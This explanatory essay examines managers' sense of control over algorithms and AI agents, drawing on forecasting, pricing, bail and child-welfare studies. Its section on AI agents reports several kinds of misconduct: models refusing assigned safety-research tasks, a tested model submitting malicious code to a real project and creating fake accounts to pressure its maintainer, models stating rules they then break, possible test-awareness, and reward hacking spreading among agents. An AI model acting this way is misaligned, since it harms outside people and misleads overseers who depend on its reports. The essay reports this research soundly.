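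Participants here showed no algorithm aversion to overcome. In other experiments, some apparent aversion may be a preference for one's own judgement, which Sele and Chugunova excluded from the choice. The task probably matters as well. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and respondents from the US military academy at West Point identified aircraft with the help of advice. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments, suggests a way to reconcile such results: people readily rely on algorithms for support, sometimes too much, but resist handing over the decision completely.

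The people who could adjust the estimates made slightly worse forecasts, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, against 17.4 for those who had to submit the estimates unchanged. They changed 64 per cent of the more accurate estimates but only 60 per cent of the worst ones, which were at least 26 percentiles out. When they changed one of the worst, they moved it less than they moved the more accurate ones. They also changed the algorithm's estimates by smaller amounts than another person's, which Sele and Chugunova read as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation too closely.

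An estimate is usually far off because the student did much better or worse than the nine facts suggest. Participants saw only those facts, so they probably could not tell which estimates needed correcting. Even so, the participants who could adjust were more confident in the forecasts they submitted, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. Confidence rose even though accuracy fell, but confidence in a forecast is not quite the same as a belief about what one's own changes contributed.

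### Do people want this from AI agents?

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking each about nine of 45 possible tasks. Many wrote that they would let an AI agent do much of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or made the final decision. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication than professional work or anything to do with their health. Wheeler and colleagues also describe a study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary.

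Other workers want to delegate more to AI than their workplace allows. In *A Human-in-Control Model*, Afiouni and Pinsonneault (2026) argue that these workers can feel deprived and have to find ways of restoring their sense of control. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how common this is. None of this work looks at managers specifically. Participants in the betting experiments gave up money for the final decision, whereas survey respondents only had to say they wanted it.

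### How firms end up with token control

A firm that buys an automated decision system needs its staff to use it. If letting staff adjust the results makes them more willing to use the system, and allowing small adjustments works about as well as allowing large ones, the firm has little reason to allow large ones. Large adjustments also give staff more room to make good forecasts worse. Dietvorst and colleagues advise managers to let employees make limited changes for these reasons.

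Suppose the lender lets underwriters move any applicant's score by five points. They can then change the decision only for applicants within five points of the cutoff. If 300 of the week's 10,000 applications fall in that range, the underwriters can't change the decision on the other 9,700. They may still be happy with this and use the system willingly. The danger is that the head of lending later counts the adjustment as a safeguard, although the firm introduced it to get underwriters to accept the system.

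Being able to adjust a system can also increase people's trust in it. In the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 30 per cent of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged in the next round, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. Some of that difference may have arisen because people in the second group had made no forecasts of their own and so had not learned how inaccurate their forecasts would be. These experiments did not track purchases by real firms, so extending the results from individual choices to what companies buy is an inference.

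### When keeping control makes sense

In the second round of that third experiment, participants who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles on average. Those who settled for adjusting the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9, about the same as those who used them unchanged. Participants had chosen their own method by then, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the randomised comparisons in the first two experiments point in the same direction. Permission to adjust improved results because it persuaded people to use the model. Bohlen and colleagues found this too. The average error was 128 bicycles among people who could only accept or reject the model's forecasts, and 110 among those who could adjust them by up to 50.

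Giving staff a limited right to adjust a system's results is therefore worthwhile if they would otherwise ignore the system. If they would otherwise accept its results, as in the experiment by Sele and Chugunova, the same right can make decisions slightly worse.

People may also have good reasons for wanting control that these tasks left out. The people making forecasts about students knew nothing that the model didn't, while underwriters sometimes know more than the score reflects. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the model lacks. Accountability is another reason. A head of lending who has to answer for a wrongful refusal needs some way to reverse it, even if her reversals have no visible effect on the average default rate.

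Owens and colleagues point out that giving up money for control is not clearly a mistake if a person values control for itself. But their participants gave up their own earnings, whereas when a manager keeps a decision for the pleasure of making it, the firm or its customers may bear the loss. A manager who has private information or a duty to correct errors needs enough control to change the decision. For example, if an underwriter discovers a forged payslip in an application that scored 40 points above the cutoff, permission to move the score by five points is not enough to reject it.

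## How settings, simulations and instructions create a feeling of steering

Managers do much of their work on an automated decision system before any case arrives. A head of lending, for example, tries out cutoffs in a simulation, asks the vendor for an extra setting, reads how the score works, or rewrites the instructions for an AI agent. This work takes effort, and most of it produces a visible response within seconds. In some experiments, similar activities raised people's confidence without improving their results.

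### What-if tools

A what-if tool lets a manager enter a possible decision and see a forecast of its consequences. It doesn't propose decisions, so the manager still has to think of a good one herself.

A planner who chooses among five production levels each month for a year has 5¹², or about 244 million, possible plans. If she tries 30 of them, the best will almost certainly have a lower forecast cost than the first, and she will feel that the tool is working. But she is comparing that plan with her own first attempt, and to judge the tool she would have to compare it with what she would have chosen without the tool.

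The forecast may be wrong as well. A lender's records show repayment only for people who received loans, so a simulation built on them has the least evidence about applicants below the current cutoff. If the head of lending tries a lower cutoff, the simulation will still return a precise default rate. She sees how the forecast changes, but she won't know for a year or more whether borrowers default at the predicted rate.

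### Building and customising the system

*Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control* (Kahai, Solieri and Felo, 1998) reports a laboratory experiment in which people had higher expectations of success when they helped build the decision model they used and enter its data. Familiarity with running the model and with the situation also raised their expectations. These increases were unrelated to how well people decided.

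Involvement and familiarity are two of the skill cues Langer proposed. The large tests by Klusowski and colleagues do not contradict this result, because they cast doubt on a different cue, choice. But Kahai and colleagues, like Langer, measured expected success rather than belief in one's own influence.

Their findings about what confident people wanted to do next may matter more to a firm. People with higher expectations were in a better mood, less inclined to think further before deciding, and more likely to want to refine the model they had than to create another. A head of lending with high expectations would adjust the cutoff by a few points without asking whether "90 days late" was the right thing to predict.

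In *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, Solomon (2015) separated the feeling of having customised a system from any real effect on its advice. People predicted the results of baseball games with the help of a decision aid. Some believed they had customised its logic, while others received identical recommendations without customising anything. The first group followed the recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were good or poor.

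Solomon tested whether the effect arose because people thought they had improved the aid, and found that it did not. People were, however, more likely to agree with a recommendation that appeared consistent with how they had configured the aid. An underwriter who has told a scoring tool to give more weight to job stability may therefore accept a refusal that mentions a recent job change, because it looks like her own reasoning. Her behaviour could change in this way even if she would say that her settings hardly matter.

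In another of Solomon's experiments, the settings did affect the advice. People who could customise a tool that recommended exercise activities again agreed with it more than people who received recommendations of similar quality from a version they could not customise. People with no tool made equally good decisions. A firm could easily miss this, because staff who customise a tool and then agree with it look like satisfied users of a well-adjusted system.

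### Settings that do nothing

Some pedestrian crossings and lifts have buttons that do nothing. Designers defend them as harmless and say they give people a sense of control. *The illusion of control: Placebo effects of control settings* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) examines whether settings on a social media feed could work in the same way. In an interview study and an online study, people were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

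That last finding suggests that managers may not notice when a setting is useless. A manager who blames the value she chose will try another one instead of telling the vendor that the setting is broken.

*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, 2025), a later and larger study, found a much weaker effect. It analysed results from 762 American adults who browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, while others had an identical slider that shuffled the posts and showed a different seventh of them at each position. Having a slider raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points on average on a seven-point scale, with a 96 per cent chance that the increase was below 0.45. The original study had found an increase of about 1 point.

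Only 28 per cent of the people with the fake slider used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 per cent, though the uncertainty range only just includes no effect. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original slider may have been useful even when it was fake, because the earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time and moving the slider let people see more. People in the new study could scroll to see more posts.

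In follow-up experiments with 123 regular Twitter users, people reported more control when they had a slider, even if they never touched it. Hsu and colleagues think people who used the slider and people who didn't may have understood the question differently. Those who left it alone may have meant that they could change the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had changed it. A survey that asks managers whether they "feel in control" of a system will have the same ambiguity.

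It is unclear how much of this applies to managers. Someone briefly browsing a feed has little reason to care what a slider does. A manager who has asked for a setting, waited for it and explained it to her director expects more from it, and Hsu and colleagues found that expectations most likely caused the small effect they saw.

Expectations can also fade with use. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In two of three rounds, the researchers falsely told them that AI was assisting the mouse. The students expected to do better in those rounds, but they did not, and afterwards they rated the mouse as no easier to use. Clicking on targets gives people immediate evidence of how well they are doing, which a loan decision does not.

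### Explanations

An explanation can make a person feel more in control of a system without increasing her control. If a system shows an underwriter that a short employment history lowered an applicant's score, she understands the refusal better but has no more power to change it. The explanation helps her steer the system only if it shows her something she can act on, such as a wrong date in the file.

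In the exercise experiment, people who thought they understood the tool's logic were more likely to follow its recommendations regardless of quality. Solomon measured this sense of clarity but did not assign people to it, so people who already liked the recommendations may instead have decided that the logic must be clear. Schaffer (2017), in *A Quantitative Investigation into the Design Trade-offs in Decision Support Systems*, did vary what people received. Explanations of complex algorithms, and control over them, increased people's trust and readiness to follow advice, but also led them to form false beliefs about the data.

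People also supply their own explanations when a system gives none. In *Sensemaking and AI*, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) gave people unexpected AI suggestions without reasons during a reasoning task. People whose own approach had just failed were more likely to accept the suggestion blindly or to work hard at explaining it. In think-aloud recordings, some participants abandoned the task to search for reasons the AI might be right, and ignored other clues. An underwriter who works out a plausible explanation for a strange score may feel that she has checked the score.

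Even so, explanations do not reliably win people over, as the bicycle-rental experiment by Bohlen and colleagues showed. These experiments also did not separately measure whether people believed they controlled the adviser, which is different from following its advice more readily.

### Written instructions

For an AI agent built on a language model (software trained on large amounts of text), the main setting is a written instruction. Managers can write one in ordinary language, revise it in a minute and read the agent's reply. Writing a page of instructions takes far more involvement than moving a slider, and it is as familiar as writing a memo to staff. None of the experiments on involvement and customisation used AI agents, but if their results apply here, writing instructions should make managers especially confident.

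Instructions also work less predictably than older settings. With a cutoff of 220, every score of 219 gets the same result. The model processes an instruction such as "never contact an applicant's employer" along with everything else in the task, and the instruction makes some actions more likely and others less. Its effect is therefore a change in probability, which a manager can measure only by running the agent many times with the instruction and many times without it.

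In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models on safety research. They confirmed no case in which a model sabotaged the work, but two of the models often refused assigned tasks. A manager whose agent refuses to process a file knows that her instruction has failed, but she may see no sign of a problem when an agent finishes the task in a way she didn't intend.

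### A test in which facts made no difference

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access on and without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

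Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the attack in a simulation to see what would have stopped it. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Then they let the agent continue.

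The additions did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. The additions did change the model's answers when the researchers asked it directly about the same situations. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

This is worrying for managers, because asking an agent whether it has understood an instruction is a natural way to check. The head of lending might ask, "Are you allowed to contact the applicant's employer?", get a correct and well-reasoned no, and conclude that the agent will follow the rule. In the AISI replays, the researchers could infer almost nothing from such an answer about what Mythos 5 would do in the middle of a difficult task.

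An explicit prohibition worked much better than the facts. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so the attack rate fell from 100 per cent to 12 per cent. With only 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would often appear in the operator's or user's instructions, not in the agent's own summary, so the test may understate how well a prohibition works in its usual place.

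Whether a 12 per cent failure rate counts as good control depends on what the manager is trying to prevent. An instruction that works 88 per cent of the time is very useful for a preference about tone or formatting, but a poor safeguard against something that must never happen. If an agent has a 12 per cent chance of breaking a prohibition on each of ten separate occasions, the chance of at least one breach is 72 per cent. The AISI figure comes from an agent already on the point of attacking, so nobody should expect that rate in routine office work.

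### Choosing the model

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same kind of replay on other models. Six of the seven they tested, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where their answers to direct questions stated that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

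The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which produced no attacks to analyse. The researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning more often included the possibility that it was being tested. If so, its good test results would be a less reliable guide to how it behaves in actual use.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic also replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Replacing the model therefore changed the outcome a great deal, even though adding facts had not. A firm that buys its agents may have more control through its choice of model than through most of what its managers write afterwards, much as choosing what a scoring system predicts matters more than choosing its cutoff.

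A newer model is not always safer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors, again in simulated hacking tests with safeguards off. A manager therefore has to retest her instructions when the vendor replaces the model, even if she has not changed them.

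### Correcting one agent among many

Firms increasingly run agents in teams, and a manager may try to steer a whole team by correcting one agent. Suppose one of the lender's agents marks missing payslips as received because this closes files faster. A supervisor notices, rejects the file and sees the agent redo it properly. She has good reason to think her correction worked on that file, but she may never check how it affected the other agents.

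*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports that agents became much more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate do so, and that rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop the spread. If the lender's agents can see each other's work, the supervisor's rejection may fix one file while the shortcut spreads to hundreds of others.

These AI studies measured actual control but not how well managers expected their instructions or corrections to work, so they cannot show that managers overestimate how well these work. A manager who reads about the AISI test may well trust her instructions too little.

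The lender could test how accurately the manager who wrote the rule about employers judges its effect. She would first estimate how many breaches the rule prevents in 200 test files, and the lender would then run the agent on those files with and without the rule. If she estimated 40, and the agent contacted an employer 12 times without the rule and 8 times with it, the rule prevented 4 breaches and she overestimated its effect tenfold. Firms are likely to skip the run without the rule, because a manager who sees 192 clean files out of 200 can already attribute that result to her instruction.

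## What happens when managers override the system

An override improves the outcome only if the system's decision would have turned out worse, and people rarely find out whether it would have. A shop that cuts the price of a coat from €80 to €60 sees how many coats it sells at €60 but can only guess how many it would have sold at €80.

### Measuring the value of an override

Comparing the cases managers overrode with those they left alone is misleading, because managers choose which cases to override and may pick the harder ones.

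A firm can avoid this problem by letting managers propose overrides as usual and then blocking some of them at random. The blocked proposals differ from the others only by chance, so a consistent difference in results must come from the overrides. This works well for retailers, who see sales and profits whichever price they charge.

In lending and in the courts, the decision often determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. To assess an underwriter's refusals, researchers have to get the lender to lend to some of the applicants she rejected, or estimate the missing outcomes.

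### Car parts and clothes

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool when deciding which parts to stop stocking. On average, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. Overrides raised profitability for parts in the growth stage of their life cycle but lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a tool that relies on past sales has little data on a new part, while a merchant may have noticed that garages are starting to ask for it. Once a part has a long sales record, the merchant is less likely to know anything that isn't in the record.

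*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two much bigger experiments run by Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Each week, an algorithm sets a discount of 0 to 70 per cent for each product in each country, aiming for the highest profit that meets a revenue target. Category managers, who specialise in one part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it with a lower price. They always propose the same discount for every country, though demand differs between countries. At the time of the study, these overrides accounted for about 15 per cent of revenue but only 7 per cent of profit.

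The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the commercial risk, the researchers included only the half of the proposed overrides that ranked worst on the company's own profit margin forecasts. They blocked the overrides for a random selection of product groups, without telling the category managers. Blocking them raised prices by 30 per cent and cut sales by 65 per cent, yet profit rose by 237 per cent. The profit increase is so large partly because these products made little money with the overrides in place.

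A category manager would have had good reason to feel in control of these products. She cut prices to sell more, and the products sold nearly three times as much as they would have without her discounts. Her control over sales was real, but the discounts reduced profit.

The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries over 13 days, and this time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. Among the products that managers had wanted to change, blocking raised prices by about 14 per cent and cut revenue by 38 per cent, but had no statistically significant effect on profit overall. Blocking the overrides with above-median predicted quality reduced profit. Blocking the rest seemed to raise it, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

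Zalando could therefore use its own forecasts to tell good overrides from bad ones in advance, at least roughly. This is surprising if good overrides come from knowledge that the forecasts lack. Huelden and colleagues think the explanation is the safety limits the company places on the algorithm, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. A manager can break those limits, which is probably a good idea when the forecast also favours her price.

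Both experiments were short, so they may have missed benefits of overrides that appear later. A manager who marks down winter boots to avoid a full warehouse in spring may seem to have made a mistake after two weeks, even if the decision looks right by the end of the season.

### Why Zara's managers departed from the recommendations

In 2008, the Spanish fashion chain Zara tested a system that recommended clearance prices and found that it increased revenue by almost 6 per cent. When the company introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored the recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, used data from seven clearance sales to find out why.

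Before the system was introduced, managers set prices by looking at how long the stock would last, and merged price categories to reduce the number of decisions. Many continued to do so afterwards. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week needed to sell the remaining stock was associated with a 2.3 per cent higher probability that managers would depart from the recommendation, and with 10.8 per cent larger departures. Each additional price a manager had to set was associated with a 6.8 per cent higher probability and 22.6 per cent larger departures. Neither the amount of unsold stock nor the number of prices to set gives a manager special knowledge of what customers will pay. Franchise managers with more prices to set showed a weak tendency to follow the system more often.

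Zara then changed what managers saw on the screen. It first displayed the revenue measure that the system was maximising, which had no significant effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. It later added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes in place, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4 per cent, and revenue improved. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca were studying why managers departed from the system, so their results don't put a value on each departure, but they suggest that many departures came from habit.

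### Judges who overrule a risk score

In the United States, bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and recommends release or detention. Judges can overrule either recommendation.

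Comparing misconduct rates alone would favour strict judges. Suppose the algorithm would release 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them (20 per cent) would miss court or face a new arrest. A judge releases 70, of whom 12 (17 per cent) do so. Her rate is lower, but she also released fewer people. A fair comparison is with the 70 defendants whom the algorithm rates as safest. If only 10 of those would have missed court or faced a new arrest, her choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

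But the judge detained some of those 70, so nobody saw how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by comparing judges in the same court, which assigns cases roughly at random, so different judges see similar defendants. The more lenient judges release nearly everyone with a low risk score. From how misconduct changes between stricter and more lenient judges, the researchers estimated what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given score. They repeated this for many scores so they could compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

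On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of judges did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent could have done better by choosing at random. These results depend on the estimates of the missing outcomes, but they changed little when the researchers used other estimation methods and other definitions of misconduct.

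Skilled and unskilled judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, although the skilled ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They used the information in the algorithm in much the same way, but differed in how they used information it lacked. Unskilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating risk factors. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, the unskilled judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the skilled ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, also describes a study of sentencing in which race helped predict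 when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. This suggests that judges did not know which group they were in, since a judge who knew her overrides did harm would presumably make fewer of them. The similar override rates are only indirect evidence of an illusion of control, because a judge may overrule a recommendation to release someone without expecting to be right, for instance because she fears blame if he reoffends.

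### Call workers and a faulty score

The best evidence for letting people override an automated system comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. The system labeled investigation mandatory for the highest-risk reports, but a worker could close one without investigating if a supervisor approved.

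The county later discovered that a glitch had fed wrong values into the score, often zeros in place of the recorded values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, but around 30 per cent of the others. The extra investigations were worthwhile, because the county accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families it investigated in that score range.

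Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports labelled "mandatory", and still investigated 57 per cent of those given the label by mistake. For lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers recognised overestimates.

The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the score. They could hear the caller's account and look up the county's records, which still held the correct data. Anyone who gives the records some weight will depart from the score more often when the two disagree, even without suspecting a fault. This still helps protect against a faulty system, but only when people have a separate source of information. An underwriter who sees only a score and the faulty inputs behind it would not have this protection.

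Experience probably mattered too, because these workers had learned to judge reports before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired later would do as well. The comparison also doesn't show how often workers were right about the children. An "erroneous" score here is one that differs from what the model should have calculated, and the model itself can be wrong. Most of the errors caused by the glitch were also small.

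### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying, renovating and reselling houses in 2018. It closed this business, Zillow Offers, in November 2021. Much of the coverage blamed an algorithm. The *Wall Street Journal*'s summary of *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021) attributed the closure to the difficulty of getting the algorithm right. Shareholders who sued the company said that its managers had overridden the algorithm.

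The company blamed the housing market. In its third-quarter results, Zillow Group (2021) reduced the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Chief executive Rich Barton said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. He told investors that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021).

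The shareholders' complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), alleges that Zillow was missing its targets for buying houses and had concluded that its models underestimated how fast prices were rising. Managers then began "Project Ketchup", in which they allegedly raised offers by an average of 4 to 8 per cent above the prices that the algorithm and pricing analysts had indicated, from about June to August 2021. Purchases more than doubled in a single quarter, according to the court's account of the complaint in *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). Managers also cut the rates they paid contractors, who began turning down work, and a backlog of unrenovated houses built up. In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported.

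No court has established that these allegations are true. Zillow denied fraud. In October 2026 it agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, but a judge still has to approve the settlement, according to Stempel (2026) in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*.

By a rough calculation, the alleged increases could equal between half and nearly all of Zillow's $304 million write-down. When it closed the business, Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. An increase of 4 to 8 per cent would account for about $15,000 to $30,000 of that price. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each house that Zillow bought in the third quarter. The calculation assumes that managers raised their offers on all of those houses.

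The market still mattered, because whether the increases were a mistake depended on where prices went next. In the second quarter, Zillow had made a return of almost 6 per cent per house, although it aimed to stay within 2 per cent of breaking even. Jeremy Wacksman, then its chief operating officer, attributed much of this to rising house prices. Raising offers was a reasonable response to models that had been too cautious, and it might have cost little if prices had kept climbing at the same rate. Zillow would have had to make some offers without the increases, in the same cities and weeks, to separate their effect from that of the market.

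The complaint also alleges that Zillow told investors the rise in purchases came from better pricing models and strong demand, and did not mention that managers had raised the offers. If so, the company credited the system with something its managers had done, which is the reverse of an illusion of control, though what executives tell investors is poor evidence of what they believe. Either way, managers would have seen purchases go up soon after they raised the offers, long before they knew what the houses would sell for.

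### When an override is likely to help

Private information can help people override a system correctly, but it is not enough on its own. The unskilled judges had private information too, and used it to make worse decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite mixed results from other professions. Managers who often overruled a hiring test made worse hires, and many doctors who departed from guidelines for a heart condition did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

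Overrides are more likely to help when the information behind them points to a specific error. An underwriter who finds a forged payslip knows which input is wrong and in which direction the score is off. If she only has a bad feeling about an applicant, she can't say what the score has missed, and she may be reacting to another borrower's recent default. The evidence for this condition comes from comparing different settings, since none of these studies randomly varied how clear the sign of an error was. The call workers did well when accurate records contradicted a score that was too low, whereas many of Zara's managers departed from recommendations that had nothing visibly wrong with them.

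The size of an override is a less reliable guide to whether it will help. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca review research in which only small overrides helped in one setting and only large ones in another. Small adjustments are enough to satisfy many people's desire for control, but a lender that allows its underwriters nothing larger could be blocking their best overrides.

To be useful, feedback has to cover the result the firm cares about and give people something to compare it with. Zalando's managers could see how sales responded to a discount, but they needed to know what profit would have been without it. At Zara, showing managers the revenue measure had no effect until they also had a reference point. Bail judges can learn whether someone they released committed a crime, but not whether someone they detained would have committed one.

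## Why human reviewers miss the system's errors

Many of the bail judges changed decisions that they should have left alone. People who review a system's decisions can also let wrong ones through. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that she corrects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of its right decisions that she changes. A firm that treats its reviewers as a safeguard is counting on a high catch rate, which it may not get for several reasons.

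### Watching for rare errors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how engineers automated the routine work in industrial plants and left operators to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for a rare signal, Bainbridge argued that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

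The half-hour limit may not apply to an underwriter, who has to respond to every application rather than watch a dial. But the errors she has to catch are also rare. If 2 per cent of the system's decisions are wrong, even careful checks will find nothing about 49 times in 50.

Bainbridge's other objection applies even to a reviewer who never tires. A firm installs software because it makes better decisions than the staff, and then asks the staff to check those decisions. If the software considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the reviewer can't follow its working and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. For example, an underwriter can check whether a payslip is genuine, but has no comparable way to check whether an applicant's risk of default is 7 per cent or 12.

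### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it makes people miss failures. Participants in a simulated flight steered and managed the fuel by hand for 30 minutes at a time, while software watched for engine malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the software missed. For some participants the software's reliability stayed the same, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than the others.

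Participants detected failures very well when monitoring the engine was their only task, regardless of how reliable the software was. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from having other work to do. People seem to have focused on the tasks that visibly needed their attention, which is reasonable as long as the software works. Underwriters who chase documents and answer the phone between reviews are in a similar position.

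Automation bias covers two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In *Automation*, Skitka tested for both with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the instruments were always right.

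The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Students using the aid therefore caught about 59 per cent of its omissions and about 35 per cent of its wrong instructions.

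The students thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. They believed it failed about three times as often as it did, yet they still didn't check the gauges often enough to make up for its failures. Too much faith in the aid therefore does not explain this. A head of lending who reminds her staff that the system makes mistakes may be telling them something they already know.

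Aviation Today (2000) treated the findings as a warning about cockpit design. However, students with the aid handled more events correctly, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7, because the aid helped them with the 88 events on which it worked properly. A firm could have good reason to adopt such an aid and still be wrong to expect its users to catch its failures.

### Why a better system may get less checking

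Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that reviewers check less as a system improves because checking becomes less worthwhile. In the paper's model, a reviewer can either accept a recommendation or make the effort to check it, which always gives her the right answer. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to her and the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 0.15. If the recommendation has a 75 per cent chance of being right, checking adds 0.25 to her expected result, so she checks and is always right. If it has a 90 per cent chance of being right, checking adds only 0.10, so she accepts it and is right 90 per cent of the time. The better system therefore leads to worse decisions, even though she acts sensibly in both cases.

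To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. The recruiters decided whether each applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from software and knew roughly how often it was right. The results below come from the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and adjust for differences between the recruiters.

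| How often the recommendations were right | How often the recruiters were right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| More than 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

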